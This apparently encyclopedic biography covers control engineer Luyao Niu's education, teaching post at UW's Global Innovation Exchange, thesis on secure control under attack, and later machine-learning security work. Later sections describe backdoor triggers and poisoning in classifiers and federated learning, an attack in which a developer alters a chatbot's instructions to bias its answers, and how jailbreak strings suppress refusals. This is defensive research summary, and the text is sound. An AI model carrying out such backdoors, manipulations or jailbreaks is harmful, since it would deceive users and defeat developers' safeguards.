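# Luyao Niu: from control-systems security to language model safety

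## Education, appointments and current post

Luyao Niu is an engineer who studies how to keep automated systems safe when they are attacked. He is an assistant teaching professor at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle, with a joint appointment in the electrical and computer engineering department and the Global Innovation Exchange, the university's institute for engineering and business. Most of his papers concern cyber-physical systems, such as drones, power grids and traffic systems, in which computers and networks run a physical process. His doctoral thesis, completed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) in Massachusetts in 2022, dealt with controlling such systems under attack.

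Since 2023 he has also published papers on large language models, which are AI models that write text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). Some of these papers deal with jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. *SafeDecoding* (2024) proposes a defence against them.

Luyao Niu, a control engineer, came to language model safety partly through a job he took in 2022 at a security laboratory in Seattle. There he began to mentor two doctoral students, Fengqing Jiang and Zhangchen Xu, who went on to write language model papers with him. The subject also fits the aim he gives in his *Curriculum Vitae*, "trustworthy autonomy in adversarial environments", and he lists safe AI there alongside robust control and the resilience of cyber systems. Although a drone's controller and a chatbot work very differently,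 an engineer studying either has to assume that an opponent will tamper with its inputs, and then work out what the system will still do. At first, Niu wrote little about language models. Of the 8 journal articles and 40 conference and workshop papers he had listed by May 2024, only three were about them.

### Degrees

Niu studied electro-mechanical engineering at Xidian University in Xi'an, China, from 2009 to 2013. He then completed a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at WPI in 2015 under Kaveh Pahlavan. His work with Pahlavan did not involve security. Their joint paper, from 2016, is about the accuracy of Wi-Fi localization, in which a device estimates its position by comparing the radio signals around it with a stored collection of readings. For this paper, a robot gathered some of the readings and people gathered others.

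Two more papers from 2016, both with Y. Guo, concern data centres and demand response, the practice of cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is short of power. One uses Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among parties who have to agree on the split. He used game theory again in the first of his papers to win an award, and in much of what he later wrote about attackers.

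Niu did his doctorate at WPI from 2016 to 2022 under Andrew Clark, who has since moved to Washington University in St. Louis. Clark co-authored every paper on Niu's list from 2018 through 2022, so Niu's shift to control systems under attack coincides with his change of adviser. Niu first taught in autumn 2020, as an assistant on WPI's introductory course in electrical and computer engineering, where he led the weekly lab sessions.

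### The Network Security Lab

In 2022 Niu became a postdoctoral scholar in the Network Security Lab, part of UW's electrical and computer engineering department, with Radha Poovendran as his adviser. The two had been co-authors since 2019, when Niu was a student on the other side of the country.

Poovendran founded and directs the lab, and he is a former chair of the department. His department biography lists research on the security of wireless and sensor networks, privacy and anonymity in public wireless networks, cyber-physical systems, and adversarial modeling, which means describing mathematically what an attacker can see and do. He is also associate director of research at the university's centre for information assurance (protecting information and the systems that hold it).

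The projects on his page give a better idea of the range. ADAPT concerns defences against advanced persistent threats, in which an intruder stays hidden inside a network for a long time. L2RAVE is about self-managing computer systems that must learn to reason while an adversary interferes. SOTERIA concerns the resilience of CAN, the standard by which the electronic parts of a car exchange messages, and of BFT++, a design that helps a controller recover from a cyberattack. None of the three has language models in its title, but the lab had taken up machine learning. Gillam (2024), in *UW ECE welcomes six new faculty members*, reports that Dinuka Sahabandu, another postdoctoral researcher there and a frequent co-author of Niu's, was working on projects in machine learning, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity.

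During his postdoctoral years, Niu taught two undergraduate courses in the department, one in spring 2023 and one in winter 2024. He took a course-design programme from the National Effective Teaching Institute and attended university workshops on student evaluations and learning environments. In winter 2024 he served on the committee that first screens applications to the master's programme. In hindsight this looks like preparation for a teaching post, though a postdoctoral scholar seeking any faculty job might have done the same. He is also named, with Poovendran, Sahabandu and two others, on a December 2022 provisional patent for a defence against membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

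### Joining the faculty in 2024

Public records place the start of Niu's faculty appointment between May 2024 and January 2025, but none gives the exact day. His May 2024 CV still lists him as a postdoctoral scholar. The UW College of Engineering's *New faculty 2024* (2024) includes him among that year's 22 new faculty, as an assistant teaching professor joining both the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering (ECE) and the Global Innovation Exchange. It gives a start month for some of the others but not for him. His profile in UW ECE's *Core Faculty*, dated 13 January 2025, lists him in the joint role.

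The appointment therefore began after the CV of May 2024 and no later than mid-January 2025, most likely in autumn 2024. In *Teaching*, Niu lists two courses for that quarter with the code TECHIN, which belongs to the Global Innovation Exchange's degree in technology innovation. Teaching these courses does not prove that he had started the new post, since he had already taught two as a postdoctoral scholar. But those earlier courses were ordinary departmental ones, and the switch to the institute's programme fits the joint post that the college announced.

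Gillam's article of 10 September 2024 is slightly at odds with this. It introduces six new members of the department who were to start between that autumn and the autumn of 2025, including Sahabandu, who was to start in December 2024, but it does not include Niu. He may have started before the period the article covers, or the department may have left the announcement to the institute where he would mostly teach. The omission is too weak as evidence to change the estimate in either direction.

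### The Global Innovation Exchange and his teaching

UW ECE's *Faculty* directory lists Niu as an assistant teaching professor in the area of computing and networking. His fields are programming, signals, sensors and circuits, machine learning, optimization and control, and game theory. The directory lists his office as "Steve Ballmer Building, GIX".

UW and Tsinghua University in Beijing launched the Global Innovation Exchange (GIX) in September 2017 as a graduate institute in Bellevue, across Lake Washington from Seattle. According to UW ECE's *UW and China's Tsinghua University launch groundbreaking Global Innovation Exchange* (2017), Microsoft gave $40 million for the space, and Tsinghua was the first Chinese research university to build a physical presence in the United States. The founders wanted students to learn by doing projects. UW's president, Ana Mari Cauce, contrasted this with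 the traditional "sage on a stage" at the opening, according to Xconomy's *Washington Faces Outward with Opening of Global Innovation Exchange*. The 100,000-square-foot building was named after Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft.

Today GIX is an academic unit of UW, jointly supported by the College of Engineering and the Foster School of Business, according to GIX's *About the Global Innovation Exchange*. Its main degree is a Master of Science in Technology Innovation, offered full-time or in a hybrid form. The full-time version lasts 21 months and meets in person four times a week, according to GIX's *Master of Science in Technology Innovation*. The institute also runs short courses abroad and training for managers.

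Niu probably no longer works in the Ballmer Building. On 30 September 2026 the university opened a permanent home for GIX in Building 92 on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, a few miles from the old site. UW News' *UW establishes new home on Microsoft's Redmond campus* (2026) describes a 48,500-square-foot space, about half the size of the Bellevue building, with six classrooms, prototyping facilities and a studio for distance learning. Microsoft provides it rent-free, as part of a $42 million in-kind contribution. GIX now teaches both forms of the master's degree there. The directory entry predates the official opening, which would explain the Bellevue address.

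Niu teaches foundational courses at GIX. TECHIN 509, Technology Foundation, covers Python programming for software development and for handling, analysing and plotting data. In TECHIN 512, Introduction to Sensors and Circuits, students connect digital systems to the physical world with sensors and microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip. They learn to choose a sensor and design the hardware around it. A microcontroller that reads a sensor and acts on the reading is a small cyber-physical system, so this course is closer to his research than one might expect of an introductory course.

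The two earlier courses, in the department itself, were about signals. EE 241 taught Python through signal-processing projects. EE 342 covered the mathematics of discrete signals, which consist of separate samples. It included the z-transform, which turns a sequence of samples into a function that is easier to analyse, and the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks the sequence into its frequencies. His teaching page lists no course on AI safety or language models, but the list stops at autumn 2024 and he may have added subjects since.

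### What a teaching appointment means at this university

Assistant teaching professor and assistant professor are different jobs, despite their similar titles. On the tenure track, the University of Washington first appoints an assistant professor for three years and requires evidence of ability in both teaching and research. Promotion to associate professor requires substantial success in both, although an outstanding record in one can be enough in unusual cases. A full professor's research must have earned national or international recognition. Associate and full professors on this track have tenure.

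Teaching professors are not on the tenure track but can be appointed for several years, according to the University of Washington's *Assistant or Associate Teaching Professor*, a notice for a post in medical genetics. For 2024–25, the Department of Human Centered Design & Engineering, which is in the same college as Niu's department, advertised full-time, non-tenured posts for assistant teaching professors. These ran for the nine-month academic year and included a vote in the department. The university's *General Voting Guidelines* list assistant teaching professors as eligible voters, along with assistant professors. Neither notice concerns Niu's post, and he has not published the length of his appointment.

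The university also has research titles. Linda Bushnell, a co-author on several of Niu's control papers, is a research professor in his department. A teaching title still allows research. The faculty code, in University of Washington's *Chapter 24 Appointment and Promotion of Faculty Members*, commits faculty to research, teaching and service, and lets individuals decide how much weight to give each as they develop. The College of Engineering's announcement of its 2024 intake lists a "research focus" for three of the six new assistant teaching professors, including Niu, and a "teaching focus" for the others. Niu's research focus is the control, security and resilience of cyber-physical systems and complex networks, together with trustworthy machine learning. He can therefore keep publishing, and has no tenure decision that depends on it.

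### Awards

Niu lists four honours on his homepage, three for papers and one for mentoring. The three papers come from his work on control and incentives, not language models.

Niu received the Outstanding Paper Award in 2018 from GameSec, a conference on game theory and security, for a paper with Clark. They had designed a scheme of incentives to move travellers off congested roads and onto public transport. The scheme is truthful, in the economic sense that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. It is also differentially private, which puts a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn about any one traveller from the results. The two published a journal article on the same problem in 2021.

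In 2020 the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS) placed one of his papers in its best paper session, and the College of Engineering describes him as a finalist for the best paper award. The paper, written with Clark, Poovendran, Bushnell and Bhaskar Ramasubramanian, is about how to control a system that has to meet requirements with time limits when an attacker can interfere with both its timing and its actuators, the parts that carry out commands.

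Niu's 2022 honour was a reproducibility badge from the same conference, for a paper with Sahabandu, Clark and Poovendran on proving that a system stays safe when its software restarts in response to an attack. Conferences give such badges when reviewers can reproduce a paper's computational results from materials its authors supply, so the badge is a check on the work's reliability and gives little indication of how the conference ranked it.

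His department at UW gave him its Outstanding Mentorship Award in 2023. By then he had been mentoring Jiang and Xu for about a year. That year he also began mentoring Anokhi Mehta, an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, who became first author of a paper with him on the economics of small local power grids.

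## Doctoral research: proofs about control under attack

In the doctoral thesis *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Niu (2022) looks for the control policy that gives a system the best chance of completing its task under the most damaging attack. A control policy is the rule that sets which action the system takes in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. The adversary knows this policy and can tamper with the system's actuators. The problem gets harder with each chapter.

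He states the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "always avoid obstacles and eventually reach the target". Engineers already had methods for turning such a statement into a controller, but these allowed only for accidents, such as random disturbances or an imprecise model, and not for an attacker who studies a drone's policy to find its weak spot. Research on secure control did assume an intelligent attacker, but mostly with simpler goals, such as keeping a cumulative penalty low. The thesis combines the two lines of work.

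### Why the best policy can be random

Niu's model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side (here the controller) commits to a policy first and the other (the adversary) responds. The adversary can watch for as long as it likes to work out the policy before choosing its response. Both sides act simultaneously at each step, though, so the adversary knows the probabilities of the controller's next action but not the action itself.

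An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of policy. A drone can take one of two routes, and the attacker can use attack A or attack B but not both. The table gives the drone's chance of success, and the last column gives the chance it is guaranteed when the attacker knows its policy.

| Policy | Attack A | Attack B | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
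| Always route 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Route 1 with probability 0.4, otherwise route 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the drone takes route 1 with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.5*p* under attack A and 0.8 − 0.5*p* under attack B. The first probability rises with *p* and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 0.4. This random policy guarantees a 0.6 chance of success, compared with 0.4 for the better fixed route. The gain depends on the attacker not knowing the route. An attacker who saw the drone set off before choosing an attack could reduce its chance of success to 0.3 on route 1 and 0.4 on route 2, so randomising would be no better than always taking route 2.

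Niu and Clark (2019) make the same point in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, the preprint behind two of the thesis's chapters, using a robot that has to take one step to the right. The controller and attacker each choose "move" or "stay". The rules contain a slip, because an attacker who always chose "stay" would block the robot whatever the controller did. The argument works if the robot moves whenever the two choices match. A controller that chooses at random with equal probability then has an even chance of moving the robot at every step, so the robot eventually gets there. An attacker who could see each choice before making its own would hold the robot in place forever.

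### From a task to a place to reach

A real task involves many such choices in a row. In chapter 4, Niu takes four steps to reduce the whole problem to one that a computer can solve.

Niu first models the physical system as a stochastic game, in which two players' choices jointly set the probabilities of what happens next. The system's possible conditions form a continuous range, so he divides them into regions and treats each region as one state of the game. To estimate the probabilities, a program picks points in a region, applies a control input and an attack input, and simulates where the system goes. The attack may add a false signal to the command or block it. Niu calls this procedure heuristic. He notes that the choice of regions may affect the model's accuracy, but the chapter doesn't cover how to choose them.

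The requirement is written as a formula of linear temporal logic. Software can translate any such formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks progress through the task by changing state as events occur. For a drone with three deliveries, one state might mean "first parcel delivered, second still to go". Some requirements, such as patrolling forever, have no end, so the automaton accepts an infinite run if it visits some state on one list infinitely often and visits the states on a second list only finitely many times. Niu then combines the automaton with the game. Each state of the combined game pairs a location with a stage of the task, so the policy can send the drone left at a crossroads before the first delivery and send it right at the same crossroads afterwards.

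The third step turns a requirement about all future time into one about reaching certain states. Niu searches the combined game for groups of states that meet the automaton's condition and in which the controller can keep the system forever, whatever the adversary does. The search removes every control action that some attack could turn into an exit from the group, then every state that has no action left, and repeats until nothing changes. The states in the remaining groups are the accepting states. Niu proves that, for any policy that depends only on the current state of the combined game, the lowest probability of fulfilling the requirement equals the lowest probability of reaching an accepting state.

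What remains is to calculate the best chance of getting there, which he does by value iteration. The program gives each accepting state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then updates the other states, round after round:

*v*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = max over *μ*, min over *τ*, of Σ *μ*(*s*, *a*) · *τ*(*s*, *b*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) · *v*ₖ(*s*′)

Here *a* is the controller's action, *b* is the adversary's, and *μ* and *τ* are the probabilities with which each side picks its action in state *s*. *P* is the probability that the two actions move the system from *s* to *s*′, and the sum covers every combination of *a*, *b* and *s*′. The program repeats the two-route calculation at every state, using the current estimates for the neighbouring states instead of the invented success rates. It stops when no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The policy is the set of maximising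 probabilities at each state.

### What the theorem guarantees

The values never fall from one round to the next and cannot exceed 1, so they converge. Niu proves that they converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the controller commits to the best policy it can, given that the adversary will see the policy and respond as harmfully as possible.

The equation behind the update has more than one solution, although he states that it has only one. Giving every state the value 1 also satisfies it, since any average of ones is one, so the starting values matter more than his account suggests. Starting from zero avoids this false answer because each round extends the calculation by one move, and a state's value rises only if the controller can guarantee some chance of arriving from there.

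The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so Niu adds a variant that changes a state's value only when the new value is more than 1 + *ε* times the old one. For a game with *n* states whose smallest positive value is *v*₀, this variant stops within *n* · log(1/*v*₀) / log(1 + *ε*) rounds. A smaller *ε* makes the answer more precise but takes longer.

Both results are about the game. They apply to a physical drone only as far as the game's probabilities match the drone's behaviour. Those probabilities come from the sampling procedure, which has no accuracy guarantee in the chapter.

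### The simulated delivery drone

Niu tried the method on a simulated drone in a grid with nine blocks of obstacles. The drone had to leave home, deliver parcels to three addresses in a fixed order, return home and stay there, without hitting an obstacle. The combined game had 2,000 states and 41,700 transitions. An ordinary laptop took 80 seconds to build it and 45 seconds to compute the policy.

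He compared this policy with one designed as if no adversary existed, starting the drone from each of eight points at the grid's intersections. From the hardest starting point, the secure policy succeeded with probability 0.4893 and the other with 0.1701. From the easiest, the probabilities were 0.8981 and 0.6146. Niu reports an average relative gain of 90.87%, which is high partly because the other policy's success rates were low. Averaged over the eight points, the chance of success rose from about 37% to about 65%, which is still a large difference, though the best available policy failed about a third of the time.

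Within the model, the secure policy is by design the best one against the worst attack, so a policy that ignores the attacker can at most equal it. The simulation adds the size of the gap on one map and evidence that the calculation finishes in a reasonable time for a game of this size. It cannot show how a real aircraft would fare, because the grid leaves out most of the physics of flight and gives the attacker the powers that the model assumes. The chapter also does not compare the secure policy with another defence, or report how much worse it performs than a policy that ignores the attacker when nobody attacks.

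### Harder versions of the problem

Sometimes no policy can meet the whole requirement. For these cases, in chapter 5, Niu lets the system break a rule that should always hold, such as avoiding obstacles, but as rarely as possible per completed round of its task. A simulated patrol drone had an average violation cost of 23.90 with his policy and 40.52 with one that ignored the adversary. He gives the improvement as 28.67%, though the two costs imply about 41%.

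Chapter 6 deals with several requirements that may conflict. The designer assigns each a reward, and the controller tries to maximize the total. In a three-by-three grid, a patrol robot could earn 20 points for reaching a target without hitting an obstacle and 50 for catching an intruder or forcing it into the obstacle. From one starting position, Niu's policy had an expected reward of 63.9 out of 70. A robot that simply chased the intruder earned nothing, because the intruder stayed out of reach and kept drawing it away from the target. The chapter also considers an adversary who believes the controller's policy is closer to uniformly random than it is, but the 63.9 comes from the harder case in which the adversary perceives the policy correctly.

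The results so far assume that the controller and the adversary both know exactly where the system is. When sensors give only partial information, the problem is NP-hard even without an adversary, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In chapter 7, Niu instead looks for an approximate solution, a policy with a small, fixed number of memory states. In his simulations, the system reached its target more often when he gave the controller more memory, and less often when he gave the adversary more.

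An adversary can also make a controller miss a deadline by falsifying the time stamps on measurements, without touching the controller's commands. Chapter 8 covers combined attacks on timing and actuators, the subject of the paper that reached the best paper session at ICCPS in 2020. Niu extends the game so that each transition takes time. He tested the method on a simulated network of four traffic intersections, where the controller had to bring the number of vehicles on certain roads down to 10 or fewer within five time units. It could guarantee this with probability 0.723 for one road, 0.371 for two and 0.333 for three. With two simpler ways of running the lights, the adversary could cut the probability for all three roads to zero by keeping every signal red.

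### Control without a discrete model

All these methods need the discrete game, which grows quickly with the size of the system. When Niu modelled two connected water tanks, he divided the level in each into seven intervals, which gave 49 regions. Six tanks at the same resolution would need 117,649 regions, before multiplying by the number of states in the automaton. The traffic study took about 17 minutes of computing for four intersections and five time steps.

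Chapter 9 avoids the discrete model by means of control barrier functions. A control barrier function is a function of a system's state used to constrain its controls so that the state stays in a safe set. If *h*(*x*) is zero or more exactly when state *x* is safe, the controller may use only inputs that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. For the systems Niu considers, the condition is linear in the control input. A computer can therefore find the cheapest permitted input at each moment by solving a small optimisation problem, with no grid.

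To get a robot to its destination as well as keep it safe, Niu adds a second type of barrier function, which brings the system into a target set within a known time. He splits the task into stages with deadlines and adds a term that changes with time, so that each condition applies only during its stage. In his test, two robots had to visit separate regions, avoid an obstacle and stay close to each other. An earlier barrier method found no solution because it required both robots to stay in their regions at the same time, where they would have been too far apart. With the time-varying term, each robot could visit its region and then leave.

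### What the thesis leaves open

Niu describes his algorithms as sound but not complete. Any policy they return has the promised guarantee, but they may fail to find a policy when one exists. The barrier method, for example, uses one way of completing the task, chosen in advance, so it can fail when another way would have worked.

The more serious gap is that chapter 9 assumes there is no adversary. Its method avoids the computationally demanding discrete model, but the methods that withstand attack still need it. Niu acknowledges this limitation and lists barrier functions for systems under attack as future work.

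He had a partial start on this. Zhouchi Li, a labmate at WPI, had worked with him on keeping a system on course when an attacker injects false data, and in 2022 Niu, Li and Clark published a conference paper on control under sensor faults and attacks. This work again involves an adversary, but here false sensor readings give the controller wrong information about where the system is. The attacks in most of the thesis instead alter commands that the controller has already chosen. A defence against false readings does not by itself protect those commands, so the paper can close the gap only in part.

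## The move into machine learning and language models, 2022 to 2024

Niu had already worked on part of the problem that his thesis leaves open. In 2019 he and four co-authors published a paper on secure control barrier certificates, which extend barrier certificates to systems under attack. Such a certificate is a function of the system's state, and the defender can limit how much it rises whatever the adversary does. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the system meets a linear temporal logic requirement within a fixed time. The method applies to systems with continuous states. Two of the co-authors, Poovendran and Bhaskar Ramasubramanian, were already at the Network Security Lab.

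Ramasubramanian was a postdoctoral researcher there from 2018 to 2021. His poster *A Framework for Resilience and Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* lists four papers with Niu, two of them not yet accepted. It describes the contest between system and attacker as a "leader-follower stochastic game", which is the Stackelberg game of the thesis. By the end of 2021 Niu had written seven papers with Poovendran. Ramasubramanian was also a co-author on five of them, including one about reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. When Niu moved to Seattle in 2022, he joined people he already worked with.

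### The change year by year

Niu dates every paper on his CV, so counting them by date shows how far his subject changed. In the table, a paper is classed as machine learning security if it deals with attacks on a learned model or its training. Papers in which a controller merely learns are grouped with the rest.

| Year | All papers | Machine learning security | Of these, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
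| 2022 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024, to May | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Niu kept publishing on other subjects after he moved into machine learning, with ten such papers in 2023 compared with seven the year before. The machine learning papers' publication dates also lag behind the work. A conference accepted the first of them in November 2022, within a year of his arrival.

### LDL and MDTD

Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022), in *LDL*, describe the defence against membership inference that Niu and his co-authors also filed as a provisional patent. It protects classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. A classifier often fits its training records too closely. Those records then tend to lie further than new ones from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. An attacker who sees only the answers can estimate this distance by adding noise to a record until the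 answer changes. If that takes a lot of noise, the record was probably in the training data.

LDL makes the distances look alike. For each query, it runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and averages the results, so that nearby inputs get the same answer. The owner does not have to retrain the model. In tests on images, an attacker who did not know the true labels guessed correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

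An attacker who does know the labels keeps an advantage, because he can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. On a dataset of shopping records, the undefended model correctly classified all of its training records and 65.5% of the others. With equal numbers of each, this guess would be right about 67% of the time. LDL cannot reduce the attacker's accuracy far below that without making the classifier worse.

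LDL makes the classifier much worse on data of this kind anyway. On the shopping records, it cut the attacker's accuracy from 85.75% to 69%, but the model's accuracy on new records fell from 65.5% to 13.5%. The evidence for LDL also differs in kind from that in the thesis. Rajabi and colleagues chose a formula for the attacker's accuracy because it behaves properly with no noise and with unlimited noise, and then compared it with experiments, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a new attack.

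*MDTD* (Rajabi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same distance to detect backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model during training and set off by a trigger in the input. For example, a small sticker can make a backdoored model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Inputs with a trigger lie unusually far from the decision boundary. On one set of images, the average distance was 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with a white square as the trigger.

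To use MDTD, the model's user takes 500 clean inputs and estimates how much noise it takes to change the model's answer for each. The user then rejects any later input for which that amount is too far from the average. The user doesn't need to know the trigger.

The team tested the detector on five image datasets with six triggers each, against four other detectors. They report the highest score "in almost all cases", but in their own results some version of MDTD comes first in only 20 of the 30 combinations. On photographs of house numbers, a detector that analyses the frequencies in an image scored 0.99 out of 1 for every trigger, while MDTD never scored above 0.94. MDTD's advantage is that it also works on audio and on graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. An attacker who knows about MDTD can train the model to hide the difference in distance. This reduces detection, but in the team's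 tests it also reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs to below 50%.

### FedGame

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. An attacker who controls some of the clients can plant a backdoor in the shared model. Earlier defences were designed for an attacker who sticks to one strategy. In *FedGame*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023) instead treat the problem as a game in which both sides adapt.

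The server gives each client *i* a "genuine score" *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses it to weight the client's changes *g*ᵢ:

new model = old model + *η* · Σ *p*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ

where *η* sets the size of the step. To find the score, the server puts the trigger on a set of clean inputs and counts how many of them the client's model assigns to the attacker's target class. The score is 1 minus that share, so a client whose model has a working backdoor gets almost no weight.

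The server has no information about the trigger or which clients are compromised. It therefore builds a temporary model from the unweighted average of all the changes. This model probably contains the backdoor, so the server uses an existing method to work out a trigger and target class from it, then uses the result to test each client.

The attacker's main choice is *r*ᵢ, the fraction of a compromised client's data to poison. More poison makes the backdoor stronger but lowers the client's score. Together, the two sides' aims give this game:

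min over the server's guess, max over the attacker's choices, of
Σ *p* (compromised clients) − Σ *p* (honest clients) + *λ* Σ *r* (compromised clients)

Here *λ* is the value that the attacker puts on a stronger backdoor.

FedGame uses game theory, as the control work did. Jia and colleagues call their model a "zero-sum Stackelberg game", the same term Ramasubramanian's poster uses for control systems. Their solution is much rougher than the one in Niu's thesis, where he proves that his calculation converges to an equilibrium. In FedGame both sides approximate. The server relies on the temporary model because it cannot tell who is compromised, and the attacker estimates the scores with his own trigger because he cannot see the server's guess.

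The team proves that the model trained under attack stays within a certain distance of the model that the same clients would have trained without an attack. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, but the loss of a neural network generally doesn't have this shape. It also assumes that an attack changes each client's share of the total weight by a factor between 1 − *R* and 1 + *R*, where *R* is the sum of the poisoned fractions. If the defence works perfectly and cuts off six clients out of ten, each honest client's share rises from about 0.10 to 0.25, a factor of 2.5, which requires an *R* of at least 1.5. The bound loosens as *R* grows, so it is least informative when the defence works.

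The experiments are more convincing. The table gives results for small colour images in ten classes, with six of the ten clients compromised. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, and would be about 10% by chance.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 81.08% | 8.39% |
| Plain averaging, under attack | 80.51% | 99.80% |
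| FLTrust, an earlier defence, under attack | 75.71% | 99.46% |
| FedGame, under attack | 74.81% | 8.92% |

FedGame stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by about six points. On handwritten digits, it held the attack success rate to 9.84% even with 80% of the clients compromised, while FLTrust failed almost completely. The server needs some clean data of its own, but the data can come from a different source. When the server used pictures of traffic signs, the attack success rate in the table's setting was 9.24%. The method depends on recovering the trigger, so an attacker would look for one that the search misses. The team tested triggers of different sizes and found none that evaded the defense.

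### The first language model paper

FedGame appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Niu's first language model paper, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), appeared at a workshop of the same conference. It studies services such as shopping chatbots, in which an application passes messages between a user and a language model. The paper treats the user and the model's provider as honest. The attacker is either the application's developer or an outsider who has poisoned the application's database.

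This setting resembles the control work, since the attacker leaves the model alone and tampers with its inputs and outputs. In one test, a dishonest developer altered the model's standing instructions to make it favour a particular product. When the team judged the answers themselves, they found that GPT-3.5 gave the biased answer to 97% of queries and GPT-4 to 100%, compared with 2% and 0% without an attack. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, the figures under attack were 85% for GPT-3.5 and 81% for GPT-4. Both sets of figures show a serious weakness, but the gap between them is a reason for caution about any result that depends on a model as judge.

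Jiang and colleagues propose a defence that uses digital signatures to let the user and the model check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. They prove that the defence has these two properties. Detecting attacks also relies on the language model itself, and the evidence for that part is experimental.

### The collaborators

Niu's mentees Jiang and Xu are listed first and second on the applications paper. Both were still at UW in May 2025, according to a news entry on Ramasubramanian's homepage, which also lists Bill Yuchen Lin at UW. Lin first wrote with Niu on *SafeDecoding* in 2024.

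Jinyuan Jia, FedGame's first author, visited UW as Poovendran's guest in May and June 2023, at the end of a postdoctoral year at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. By the time the paper appeared, he was at Pennsylvania State University. He co-authored four of the seven machine learning security papers that Niu had listed by May 2024.

Bo Li also co-authored four of the seven papers. FedGame gives Li's affiliation as Illinois, and in May 2024 Niu listed Li as an associate professor at the University of Chicago and as one of his four professional references. Ramasubramanian, who co-authored both control papers and later ones, moved to Western Washington University in 2021 and became an associate professor there in 2025. He directs its Safe Artificial Intelligence and Cyber-Physical Systems Lab and keeps an affiliate post at UW.

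### Control work after the first language model paper

Niu continued to work on control after he began working on language models. In 2024, conferences accepted his papers on robots with faulty sensors, controllers that receive only periodic, rounded measurements, and reinforcement learning by several machines together. A control journal accepted one on measures against epidemics. In July 2025, another conference accepted his paper on assigning tasks to a swarm under linear temporal logic, the formal language he used in his thesis.

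Of the control papers from this period, *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bears most on safety. It proposes a way to divide responsibility for a past crash among the vehicles involved. For each moment before the crash, Niu and colleagues ask how likely the crash would still have been if some vehicles had acted as safely as possible at that moment while the others did what they actually did. They assume that every vehicle acts safely from the next moment on, which isolates the effect of the choices made at the moment being examined.

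They then divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member of a group its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. In an invented example with two cars and a single moment, the chance of a crash is 1.0 if both act as they did, 0.2 if only car A acts safely, 0.6 if only car B does, and 0.1 if both do. Car A lowers the risk by 0.8 if it switches to safe driving first and by 0.5 if it switches second, an average of 0.65. The figures for car B are 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 0.25. Dividing each average by their total of 0.9 makes car A 72% responsible and car B 28%.

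Responsibility here means having been able to prevent the crash, so a driver who had right of way but could have swerved gets a share. A court might see it differently. The calculation grows quickly because each added vehicle doubles the number of groups to consider, so Niu and colleagues offer a shortcut that keeps only the vehicles that could have noticeably reduced the risk by acting alone. The shortcut would miss two drivers who could have prevented a crash only if both had acted differently. The team rebuilt three crashes from US government records in a driving simulator and applied the method to them. In one, a car hit another while making a U-turn.

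### Author positions and Niu's own account

Niu's position in the author lists differs between the two lines of work. Of the 27 papers on his CV from 2022 to May 2024, seven are on machine learning security, and he is third or fourth author of each. Of the other 20, he is first author of eight, second of eleven and third of one. *Who is Responsible?* continues the pattern, with Niu as first author. Author order is poor evidence of who did what. A note on one of the seven, from 2024, marks Niu, Jiang and Xu as equal contributors, although Niu is listed third. The order can also differ between sources. The 2019 paper on barrier certificates has Niu first on Ramasubramanian's poster and second on Niu's own CV.

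As of October 2025, Niu's homepage lists safe AI first among his three research areas. But the applications he names there are power systems, smart transportation and robotics, and he doesn't mention chatbots or other language model products. Neither the homepage nor his CV includes his reasons for taking up language models or any position on AI risk or policy.

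## Experiments and benchmarks on language models

When generating text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step, and a separate procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose the next token. The simplest kind, greedy decoding, always chooses the most probable one. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop jailbreaks during decoding. Niu is the third of the paper's six authors.

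### How SafeDecoding works

The idea came from the token probabilities of a model under attack. When Vicuna, an open chatbot model, received a harmful request with an attack string attached, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which open typical refusals such as "As an AI", were still among the top candidates. The attack had made a refusal less likely but still possible, so a defence could try to make it more likely again.

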